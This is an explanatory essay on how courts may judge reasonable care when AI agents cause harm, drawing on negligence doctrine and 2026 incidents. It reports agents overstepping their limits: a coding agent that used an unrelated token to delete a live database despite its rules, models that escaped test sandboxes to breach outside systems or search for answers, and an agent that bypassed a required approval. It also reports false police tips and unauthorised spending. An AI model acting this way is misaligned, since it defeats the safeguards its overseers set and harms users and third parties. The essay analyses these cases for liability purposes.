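# Reasonable care in deploying AI agents: how courts may judge it after harm has happened

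## AI agents, the people who deploy them and the lawsuits that follow harm

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money, with little step-by-step human direction. When an agent causes harm, the injured person may sue the company that built it or the company that deployed it, and many of those suits will depend on whether the company took reasonable care. Judges and juries decide this after the harm, when they have read the company's own paperwork and know what went wrong.

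An AI agent's output goes to other software, whereas a chatbot's goes to a person who decides what to do with it. In the usual design, a language model receives a goal and a set of tools (such as a command line, a web browser or an email account), picks a tool, gets back the result, and repeats until it finishes the task or something stops it. The damage a mistake can do therefore depends heavily on what the agent can reach, and in particular on its credentials, the passwords and access tokens that prove to another computer that a request comes from an authorised account.

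The developer is the company that trains or builds the model or the agent. There may be two developers, one that supplies the model and another that builds the product around it. The deployer is the company or person that puts the agent to work and gives it access to tools, data and accounts. The developer and deployer normally have a contract that sets out how they will divide losses. An injured outsider has typically signed nothing and may not know that an agent was involved. That person must seek compensation under tort law, the part of civil law that deals with wrongs between people who need not have any agreement with each other.

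### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live customer database. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day, while the data was still missing.

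The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used to test changes away from live customers, when it encountered a credential that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for another credential, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to send a request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, to delete a volume (roughly, a virtual disk) holding the live production database. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and wrote that he had no idea it could also destroy storage. Railway's system required no confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored in that volume.

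On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC that his team had restored the backups within 30 minutes of when he connected with Crane. The recovery reduced the harm from the loss of three months of records to a weekend of serious disruption, and that difference would matter a good deal in court.

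Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. He wrote that every Railway token carried full powers. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab disagreed in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that narrower tokens existed, some of them limited to a single project, and that the one in this case had the broadest access available. But he conceded that Railway had not made the right choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. He also acknowledged that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while deleting it the way the agent did took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to that method too.

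So a court would have at least four possibly careless parties to consider: Railway, Cursor, Anthropic and PocketOS itself. PocketOS kept a powerful token in a file the agent could read and knew of no other backup less than three months old.

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent replied with a list of the safety rules in its instructions, including a ban on destructive commands the user had not requested, and a statement that it had broken them. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weaker evidence than that, because a language model asked to explain an action will generate a plausible explanation that may not match what produced the action. It does seems clear that PocketOS had put safety rules in writing and that the agent deleted the database anyway. Crane concluded that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing". A plaintiff's lawyer could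 use that statement against any deployer who relied on instructions alone, including PocketOS.

Crane wrote that the company had contacted lawyers. No report of a lawsuit has surfaced, so PocketOS's legal position is a matter for hypotheticals.

### What a negligence claim requires

Suppose one of the rental firms sued over its lost Saturday. Its most likely tort claim would be negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take the reasonable care they owed to the injured person. In both the United States and England, the plaintiff must prove that each of four elements (duty, breach, causation and damage) is more likely than not.

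Duty means that the defendant owed this plaintiff care. Courts readily find that companies owe it to people they might physically injure, but courts in both countries often refuse to let a plaintiff recover purely financial loss in negligence. A rental firm would therefore probably begin with its contract with PocketOS. A driver left waiting at the rental counter would have no such contract and would find it even harder to recover.

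Breach means that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person in its position would have taken. One test judges use is the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented. In the PocketOS case, the argument about breach would be over quite small things, such as a token in a file or a missing confirmation step.

To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that the two are closely enough connected to meet the legal standard. Defendants in agent cases will probably argue that the agent's unplanned step broke that connection. They can also blame each other. Under tort law, a harm can have several causes, and in many American states the jury divides responsibility among the parties by percentage.

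The last element is damage, which means actual loss. Without it, nobody has a claim, even if the defendant was careless. When Railway restored the data, it undid most of the loss the rental firms could have claimed for.

A product liability claim instead concerns a defect in the thing supplied, and in some forms of the claim the maker or seller is liable even if it took all reasonable care. Whether an AI agent is a product is disputed.

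### What a deployer writes down

A plaintiff who did not witness a company's decisions about an agent has to prove breach largely from deployment records, the documents the company makes before and while it uses the agent.

The first of these is usually a risk assessment, a written estimate of what could go wrong, how likely and how bad it is, and what the company will do about it. Most describe the system and its intended use, then list the hazards in a table. Each row gives the hazard's likelihood and severity scores, the control meant to reduce the risk, the risk that remains after the control, and the person responsible. For a coding agent, one row might cover credentials that the agent could find outside its task, with a low likelihood, a very high severity, and a plan to remove long-lived tokens from programmers' machines. Writing that row is good practice, but if nobody then removes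 the tokens, a court may treat it as evidence that the company knew about the risk and didn't act.

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or misbehave before others do. A red-team report identifies the version tested and the tools it had, describes what the testers attempted and how often they succeeded, ranks the failures by seriousness, and recommends fixes. Better reports also state what the testers did not try. This matters especially for agents, because an agent that passed its tests with one set of permissions may be deployed with another.

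A sign-off is a named person's recorded approval to release or use the system. It can be as short as one line on a form, with a name, a date, a version number and any conditions, and it often includes a statement that the signer accepts the remaining risk. Once the agent is running, a log records each command, its time and the credential used to run it. A log would be far more useful than the agent's confession for working out what happened at PocketOS.

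Crane's post mentions written rules for the agent but not a risk assessment, red-team report or sign-off. This is probably ordinary for a company of that size.

### From complaint to verdict

A civil case in an American court begins when the plaintiff files a complaint, which sets out what happened and why the defendant is liable for it. The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the law offers no remedy even if every alleged fact is true. Cases that survive go into discovery, where each side can demand the other's documents and testimony. The plaintiff can then obtain the company's risk assessments and red-team reports, except those protected by privilege, which chiefly covers communications made to get legal advice. Expert witnesses give their opinions on what a careful company would have done. Either side may then seek summary judgment, a ruling without a trial,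 arguing that the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts.

The remaining claims go to trial, where a jury usually decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. Motions and appeals follow the verdict. Most cases settle at some point in this process, for an amount that depends on what the lawyers think a jury would do. In England, a judge sitting alone decides nearly all negligence cases, and in much of continental Europe, plaintiffs have far less power to demand the other side's documents.

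Jurors judge the decision to deploy an agent only after harm has happened, often years after someone approved it. The person who approved the agent had to consider a long list of possible failures, most of which never happened, but a juror spends days hearing about one failure that is known to have happened. People tend to judge an event as more predictable once they know it happened, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

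### Agents on other people's systems

Unlike PocketOS, which had chosen to use an agent, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had its systems breached by someone else's. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous agent had carried out from start to finish, reaching a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. They had got out of an isolated environment during an internal test and searched for the test's answers. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had by then reported the matter to law enforcement, though its chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

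Anthropic similarly disclosed on 30 July that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems outside the company during pre-release security testing. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), this happened because a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

Anthropic described more cases in a report published on 9 October. The one that drew attention was a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted it to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. In another case, a model submitted forms on a government site instead of stopping before that step. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, and they then found it in the site's records,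 marked as spam, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The department criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

These cases would differ from PocketOS in court because the company that built the model also ran it, which removes most of the argument about whether the developer or the deployer is to blame. A jury could also understand the mistake of leaving a test environment connected to the internet without much help from experts. Damage would be harder to show. The tip that went into a spam folder was alarming, but it did the police little harm. Hugging Face could show more damage, since its security team had to work through more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack.

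### Lawsuits in place of rules

The US government has so far preferred to leave such cases to the courts. On 15 September 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argued before a House committee against a liability exemption that he said the AI companies wanted. He told the committee that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026) suggests that the companies' positions differed: Anthropic's chief executive had proposed only a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety, whereas OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm. The following week, Bessent said in an interview that the Hugging Face breach was the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026).

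The journalist Stanciuc (2026) summarized this policy as "lawsuits, not new rules" in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, but Bessent did not use the phrase himself. After the false police tip became public, the White House's Super Intelligence Force also told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. Still, the administration is relying on liability for much of what regulation might otherwise do, and that can succeed only if injured people can win their lawsuits.

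Lawyers are unsure whether existing law can hold anyone liable when an AI agent causes harm. The clearest gap is in criminal law. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent has acted on its own, and Stanciuc quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent could do what would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable". Negligence does not require intent, so negligence claims need not have the same gap. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that state tort law could be used to hold AI companies to account, because the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. Yet he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, which would make them liable without proof of a lack of care, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability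 for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Members of both chambers are preparing bills.

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne raises the problem that reasonable care may not eliminate the risk of an agent harming outsiders. If so, a company can do everything the law requires and its agent can still cause a serious loss, which the victim bears under negligence law. Jorge Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, has nearly the opposite concern, though both could prove right in different courts. He worries that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate, and he advises deployers to document their risk controls with that in mind.

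No court ruling on whether a company was negligent in deploying an AI agent had come to light by early December 2026. In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) described the question as wide open, and only incidents and commentary have followed. The closest decision came that month from a German court, which held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers. *AI and Liability*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), places the ruling in a long line of disputes over who is responsible for published words. The case concerned text rather than an agent's actions, but it suggests that companies will struggle to disown what their systems produce. The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, has also refused to treat agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa's *Rogue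 AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026). Holding a company responsible for its agent does not settle how much care it had to take, and lawyers still have to argue that point from cases about other machines and other trades.

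## How a court decides whether care was reasonable

A court judges the decisions people made about an AI agent, such as which model they chose, what they let it access, and whether anyone watched it. The agent itself cannot be negligent, because it is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty. The court compares those decisions with what a reasonable company in the same position would have done, given what it could have known before the harm, so good intentions matter little. A jury might well believe that Crane did not know what PocketOS's token could do, but it would still have to ask whether a reasonable software company would have found out.

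The plaintiff must first name a specific precaution the company failed to take, such as giving the agent an access token with narrower permissions, and show that it would probably have prevented the harm. The company can reply that the precaution would have been too burdensome for the good it would have done, or that no one else in the industry takes it. Most of the law on breach concerns how to weigh those replies.

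### The Hand formula

The best-known way to weigh cost against risk comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Men from a tug working nearby adjusted the barge's mooring lines badly, and it drifted off with five other barges. It hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and sank. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had left 21 hours before it broke loose and had not come back.

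The barge's owner wanted compensation, and the tug's side replied that the owner had been careless too. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if

B < P × L

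Hand put no numbers into the formula. He observed that the danger from a loose barge changes with place and time, and is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that a bargee must be able to go ashore sometimes. The court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, in a harbour busy with wartime traffic. The owner recovered two thirds of the loss from the sinking and bore the rest. If PocketOS sued Cursor or Railway, it would face a similar argument about its own broad token and missing backups.

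A precaution rarely removes a risk altogether, so lawyers and economists usually state the formula in a marginal form, which compares the cost of one more precaution with the reduction in expected harm it brings:

B < (P before − P after) × L

Suppose, using invented numbers, that losing its live database would cost a company like PocketOS $4 million. While its coding agent can find a token with broad permissions, the chance of that loss is 0.5% a year. Restricting the agent's credentials would cost $8,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.1%. This would reduce the expected loss by 0.4% of $4 million, or $16,000 a year. The precaution saves twice what it costs, so a company that skips it has failed to take reasonable care.

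Now suppose the company has restricted the credentials and is considering having a person review every action that writes or changes data. The review would cost $50,000 a year and cut the chance of a deletion from 0.1% to 0.02%. That would reduce the expected loss by only $3,200, so the formula does not require the review. After a deletion, however, a lawyer could easily tell a jury that one person looking at one command would have prevented it.

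The court considers the precautions one at a time. If a defendant could present them as a package, it would have an excuse for skipping both, because together they would cost $58,000 and save $19,200. Considering them separately also lets the plaintiff look for a cheaper version of an expensive precaution. If the reviewer looked only at deletions, the cost might be $2,000 a year and the chance of harm might fall from 0.1% to 0.03%, saving $2,800, so the formula would require that precaution. Plaintiffs' lawyers will look for precautions like this. In the PocketOS incident, Railway already delayed deletions made through its dashboard, so it would have had difficulty arguing that it could not afford the same delay for the agent's route.

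All of these answers depend on probabilities that nobody knows well. Suppose the chance with the broad token was 0.2% a year and restricted credentials would still have removed four fifths of it. The expected saving would drop to $6,400, so reasonable care would no longer require the company to spend the $8,000. Few firms have the records to tell a risk of one in 200 from a risk of one in 500. The size of the possible loss can also change the result. Reviewing every write action would be worth its cost if the possible loss exceeded $62.5 million, which a payments company might well face. The loss that counts is the one a reasonable company would have expected beforehand, so Railway's recovery of the data would not make the missing precaution any less careless.

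American jurors seldom see the formula. Judges normally tell them to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the lawyers argue about cost and risk in ordinary words. English judges weigh the likelihood of harm, its seriousness and the cost of avoiding it, but do not use the formula.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the privacy and AI lawyer Nanda Min Htin doubts that the comparison works for AI, because nobody can say what B is. A doctor asked to check a tumour detector may be physically unable to see the pixel patterns it relies on, and a developer cannot inspect billions of parameters for every rare error. Htin predicts that courts will then fall back on hindsight and infer from the accident that someone must have left out a precaution. This argument is persuasive about a model's inner workings but much less so about the controls around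 the model. An access token with narrower permissions, a backup kept elsewhere and a confirmation step all have ordinary engineering costs, which a court can weigh against the risk without knowing why the agent did what it did.

### Custom and its limit

Because the numbers are so uncertain, courts rely heavily on custom, meaning what others in the same trade usually do. If most companies take a precaution, it is probably practical and worth the money, and a defendant that didn't take it will be expected to explain why. Omitting a precaution is easier to defend when hardly any companies take it.

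A defendant who followed common industry practice can still be held liable. The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), decided by Judge Learned Hand. Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. Radio broadcasts had warned of the weather, but neither tug had a working receiver, and most tug owners did not supply them. Hand still held the owners liable. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

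His barge opinion gave custom more weight. He left open whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night, and suggested that if bargees in New York Harbor customarily went home, that custom should perhaps decide the matter. Yet he also cited, with approval, an 1843 ruling against a schooner's owners who had left nobody aboard in Provincetown Harbor, even though that was the custom there. Custom probably deserves the most weight when a trade has long experience of the danger, and nobody has long experience with agents. A deployer who argued in 2026 that everyone gives coding agents broad tokens would be in much the same position as the tug owners.

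English law defers more to custom when the defendant is a professional. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* explains that *Bolam* (1957) protects a professional who follows a practice that a responsible body of the profession accepts as proper, and that *Bolitho* (1998) adds that the practice must withstand logical analysis. The tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* might have won on *Bolam* alone, since many respectable operators went to sea without radios, but they would have struggled to defend that practice under *Bolitho*. American courts give doctors similar deference but have mostly refused to treat programmers as a profession, so companies that build agents there should expect courts to apply the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*.

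The question of lagging behind a new device has now come up for AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on harm from AI on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The taskforce is a group of barristers, other lawyers and academics that works to clarify how English law applies to new technology, and its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges. Its statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. Courts don't have to follow it, but they have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, who sat on the expert group for this one.

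The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that a professional can be negligent for failing to use AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) describes the taskforce's example of a radiologist who does not use a system that is good at finding cancerous tumours. The Law Gazette noted that the same could apply to lawyers. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* objects that choosing between suitable tools is normally a matter for the professional's judgement, and it interprets the radiologist example to mean that liability will probably arise only where the choice could make a major difference to the outcome. Clyde & Co expects the *Bolam* test to remain central. Under that test, a radiologist who works unaided is not negligent as long as a responsible body of colleagues does the same and can give good reasons for it, though those reasons will get harder to give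 as the tools improve.

A company that deploys agents might face a similar argument. If an agent takes thousands of actions a day and an employee skims the logs once a week, a plaintiff could ask why the company did not use software, perhaps another AI system, to watch for deletions and payments as they happened.

### Statutes, standards and a company's own rules

Legislatures sometimes set the standard of care themselves. In most American states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence in itself if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of accident to that kind of person and the defendant has no accepted excuse. Other states treat the violation as evidence of negligence that the jury may weigh. Obeying the statute helps a defendant but does not prove that it took enough care, because a statute usually sets a minimum.

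Few statutes yet set out how to run an AI agent. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses two from California. AB 316 stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading the system's autonomy as a complete defence, but it does not specify what care requires. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, which would do little to help a car rental firm that had lost its database. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but PocketOS's coding agent would probably fall outside that category.

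Voluntary technical standards fill some of the gap. The two that come up most are the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A court can treat compliance as evidence of care and non-compliance as evidence against it. Htin wants courts to go further and presume a developer negligent after an unexplained harm unless it can produce documents showing it followed a recognised standard, and some legislatures have begun to grant protection on a similar basis. But both standards mainly describe how to organise risk management: who is responsible, how the company measures problems, and when it reviews them. A company could do all this properly and still leave a powerful token in a file the agent can read, so compliance is decent evidence that a company is generally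 careful but rather weak evidence about the precaution the plaintiff has named.

Jurors cannot be expected to know what an access token is, so both sides call expert witnesses. The taskforce thought English courts would need them too, because reasonable care is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", in words that Clyde & Co quotes. In a trial over PocketOS, one expert might testify that competent engineers use tokens with narrow permissions, and another that small firms use whichever token is easiest to create. Both could be right, and the jury would then have to decide whether common practice was also reasonable.

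A court may also judge a company's care against the company's own rules, if the plaintiff can obtain them and the judge admits them. American courts generally let jurors consider a broken internal rule but do not let the rule replace the legal standard. In a 2005 case against the Metropolitan Opera, New York's highest court held that a company is not negligent merely because it broke an internal rule stricter than the law. Otherwise, companies would be legally safer with no internal rules. A rule still shows what the company was worried about, and a plaintiff could use PocketOS's ban on destructive commands in that way.

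Public commitments carry some extra weight because outsiders may rely on them. A company that undertakes a safety task can owe a duty to do it carefully, and a broken promise may also support a claim for misrepresentation. The most obvious examples are the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which set out the tests and safeguards each company intends to apply as its models become more dangerous. These frameworks focus on catastrophes, such as help with building weapons or serious cyberattacks, so they might help the claim of someone harmed by a model that broke out of a test environment, but probably not that of a car rental firm.

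### What careful companies do with agents now

There is little established custom for deploying agents, and most of what exists is advice. NIST published its framework in 2023, before agents were in common use, and began work on standards for agents only in early 2026. Singapore has gone into more detail. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than 20 people from the country's legal community between March and May 2026, and IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) records where they agreed and disagreed. For technical measures, it refers readers to IMDA's governance framework for agents and to guidance from the Australian and Singaporean cybersecurity agencies.

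The products are better evidence of what people actually do. Yao describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, may ask for approval before it edits files, runs commands or makes network requests, while OpenAI's Codex combines approval rules with a sandbox that limits what the agent can reach. A deployer can hardly claim that such controls are unusual when the main suppliers ship them, and would need to justify switching them off for convenience.

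An approval step is effective only if it is enforced. A member of the IMDA group described an agent that had fixed a bug and needed authorisation from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval requirement and put the fix into live use. A company in that position could show a court its written approval rule, but the plaintiff would answer that the agent had been able to bypass it.

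Red-teaming has largely become customary among the leading model developers. They routinely publish the results of pre-release testing, and the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 concerned models that had escaped during this kind of testing. A leading developer that released a model without first trying to make it misbehave would struggle to persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care. For companies that build agents on someone else's model, the IMDA group's reasonable measures include testing whether the agent follows instructions and whether it tends towards illegal or unsafe acts. This is good evidence that lawyers expect such testing, but it doesn't establish that many companies do it.

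Ordinary deployers have no custom of using red teams, and a firm of PocketOS's size is unlikely to have one. It could still read the developer's test results and try the agent on a copy of its data. PocketOS did something similar by running the agent in a staging environment, but the token gave the agent access outside it. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, the lack of a custom would not decide whether care was reasonable. A bank that let an agent send payments could face losses large enough to justify a red team even if no other bank had one.

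### The developer's care and the deployer's

The IMDA group divided responsibility according to what each party controls, and tested this approach on a hypothetical case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent that Company Y built on another company's model. She has told it to ask her before doing anything sensitive. She instructs it to book a popular class when booking opens at midnight, but the cloud service holding her details is down for maintenance. The agent reasons that Alice is asleep and the class will fill up, so it hacks into the cloud provider to get the details. This causes further downtime and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves.

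| Party | What it controls | Measures the IMDA group suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, built-in limits | Train the model to follow instructions; guard against illegal and harmful acts; disclose known weaknesses |
| Company Y, which built the agent | Tools, permissions, approval features | Test for obedience and unsafe acts; give users a way to oversee the agent; disclose remaining risks |
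| Alice | Instructions, access to her data, monitoring | Tell the agent to ask first; watch what it does, within reason |
| Cloud provider | Its own security | Industry-standard protection; possibly defences aimed at agents |

The group judged Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", and doubted that such a person should have to watch an agent constantly when the purpose of using one is to avoid doing so. Members disagreed about how much the model developer should do. Some thought it should deal with general risks and leave specific ones to the companies that know how they will use the model. Others thought it should do more because it has the most control over how the model behaves. The group also recognized that everyone in the story might have taken reasonable care, which would leave the cloud provider and its customers to bear their own losses.

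The taskforce thinks English law tends to favour the model developer. In Whittaker's summary, a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application, but the developer of a general-purpose model mostly will not be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. The taskforce also thought it highly likely that a developer or deployer would be liable when an AI system causes harm by acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*). These two positions are consistent only because both depend on foreseeability, which is contentious for AI agents.

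On this approach, Cursor looks more exposed to liability than Anthropic over PocketOS, because Cursor built a product for one purpose and decided how the agent's commands would run. But Anthropic could not rely too heavily on its distance from the accident, because programmers buy models like Claude Opus 4.6 to run commands on their computers, so this was an ordinary use of a general tool. A developer that sells its own agent, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, also has no other company between it and the customer to blame.

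A&O Shearman calls companies in Cursor's position the "squeezed middle" because their customers may hold them liable, while their contracts may not let them pass the loss on to the model's developer. The taskforce added that an application developer may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has issued updates to fix dangers. A&O Shearman finds this surprising but thinks few companies will stop issuing fixes because of it, since leaving a known danger unfixed makes both an accident and a finding of carelessness more likely.

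According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce said that those who use AI to serve clients will probably be in breach if they fail to investigate a new system before relying on it, or put confidential information into a system that does not protect it. They should also understand the system well enough for the job and have a human oversee its output. A business harmed by an AI system it was using may recover less in damages if it ignored the instructions or failed to step in when errors first appeared. The owner of the *Anna C* lost a third of its claim for a similar reason.

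### Proposals for a clearer standard

Scholars disagree about whether the ordinary test is good enough. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that it nearly is. He analyses the economic effects of liability and concludes that agents mostly resemble traditional products. He thinks courts can handle uncertain causes here as they already do in medical cases, where nobody can be sure how a patient would have fared with better treatment. He would adjust the law for systems that are unusually complex or opaque, and for those that mostly benefit people other than the company running them. The last adjustment makes economic sense because a company that pays for all the harm but collects only some of the benefit may use agents less than would be best for society. A majority of the IMDA group also thought the common law could handle many cases, though they worried about how much it would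 cost victims to prove their claims.

Yao agrees that the common law has the tools but wants a more definite list of what a careful developer does. Despite its name, his "Reasonable Agent Standard" concerns the design of the system, not whether the agent behaved like a reasonable person. The agent would have to describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it, show its sources and uncertainty when someone might rely on its advice, and check during long tasks that it was still doing what the user wanted. The developer or deployer would have to keep logs that nobody could alter without detection.

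Yao thinks existing controls fall short, and one of his examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While Heyneman slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers he could not pay, they threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. Coding agents stop for approval at technical boundaries, such as running a command, but an agent can commit its user to $31,000 in an ordinary email. Yao wants agents to ask for confirmation before actions with legal consequences, including spending real money, doing something irreversible and publishing claims about other people.

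Under this standard, a user who knowingly switched to an autonomous mode would bear more of the blame, but the developer would still bear some. An instruction to send replies automatically would not cover an agent inventing defamatory replies and sending them.

Yao's standard is attractive because a court could check for its features, such as a confirmation step, without understanding machine learning. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a related approach in *Operational Agency*, in which the court examines an agent's safety architecture as a stand-in for the standard of care and then traces responsibility back to the people who shaped it. But a list of features does not settle the hard part of the breach test, because somebody still has to decide which actions are high-risk enough to need confirmation, and that depends on probability, loss and cost. Yao concedes that nobody has tested his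 standard against real court decisions, and that users may get so used to confirmation requests that they approve them without reading.

That concession leads to Htin's main complaint, which is about the human overseer. People trust automated systems too much and stop paying attention when a system usually works. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people during a simulated fire. Although the robot had malfunctioned earlier, every participant followed it towards a blocked exit when there was a clearly marked safe route. A law that requires a person to supervise an agent may therefore require something people cannot reliably do, and when the agent fails, the supervisor becomes a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for faults in the system. Htin says social workers who use predictive software are already in this position. They can be blamed for ignoring the data if they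 overrule the software and a child comes to harm, or for enforcing bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

The Hand formula can account for this if the court asks how well the reviewer would actually have performed. The $50,000 review in the earlier example saved $3,200 a year, assuming the reviewer would catch 80% of dangerous actions. A reviewer worn down by hundreds of harmless requests might catch 30%, which would reduce the saving to $1,200.

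Htin would keep the human and make the deployer responsible for giving that person a job they can do. The deployer would have to train overseers to recognize failure, show them when the system is in an unfamiliar situation, and sometimes deliberately slow the process down, for instance by having a judge write down reasons before seeing a risk score. This is compatible with the taskforce's view that failing to oversee an AI system's output is likely to be negligent. Under Htin's approach, however, an employee blamed for approving a bad command could fairly ask the company how many commands it had asked them to approve that day and how long it had given them to read each one.

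## What counts as foreseeable when an agent acts in an unplanned way

A company has to guard only against foreseeable harm, meaning harm that a reasonable company in its position would have expected. This requirement is particularly hard to apply to agents, because people use an agent to work out its own steps. Nobody at PocketOS, Cursor or Anthropic planned for the coding agent to go looking for a second credential. The defendants have a good answer if a court asks whether anyone could have predicted that step, but almost none if it asks whether an agent that can reach live data might damage it.

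### Duty, breach and proximate cause

Foreseeability comes up in the duty, breach, and proximate cause elements of an American negligence claim. Proximate cause requires the breach and the harm to be closely enough connected. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) explains how courts treat foreseeability in each element and asks how they should treat it when an AI agent injures someone.

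| Element | What foreseeability helps to decide | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Whether the defendant owed the plaintiff any care at all | Judge |
| Breach | How much care the risk called for | Jury |
| Proximate cause | Whether the harm is close enough to the risk for the defendant to pay for it | Jury |

Judges have disagreed since *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928) about whether a defendant's duty of care depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. A railroad guard accidentally caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring Helen Palsgraf, who was some distance away. Judge Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, held that the railroad owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen harm to her. Judge Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes care to everyone and that foreseeability belongs under proximate cause. Courts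 in Arizona, Wisconsin and a few other states have since removed foreseeability from duty, reasoning that it depends on the facts and so juries should decide it.

Most states have kept foreseeability as part of the duty question. Abungu relies on a 2011 survey by the law professor W. Jonathan Cardi, which found that most courts consider the plaintiff's particular injury or risk when they decide duty, and only a handful consider just the general kind of danger. A judge who considers these particulars when deciding duty can end a claim before a jury hears it.

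To decide breach, the jury asks how likely and how serious the harm would have looked to a reasonable person beforehand. The Hand formula uses both estimates. The exact injury is irrelevant to this question. Cardi gives the example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers. Jurors are supposed to consider only what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, though knowing the outcome makes that harder.

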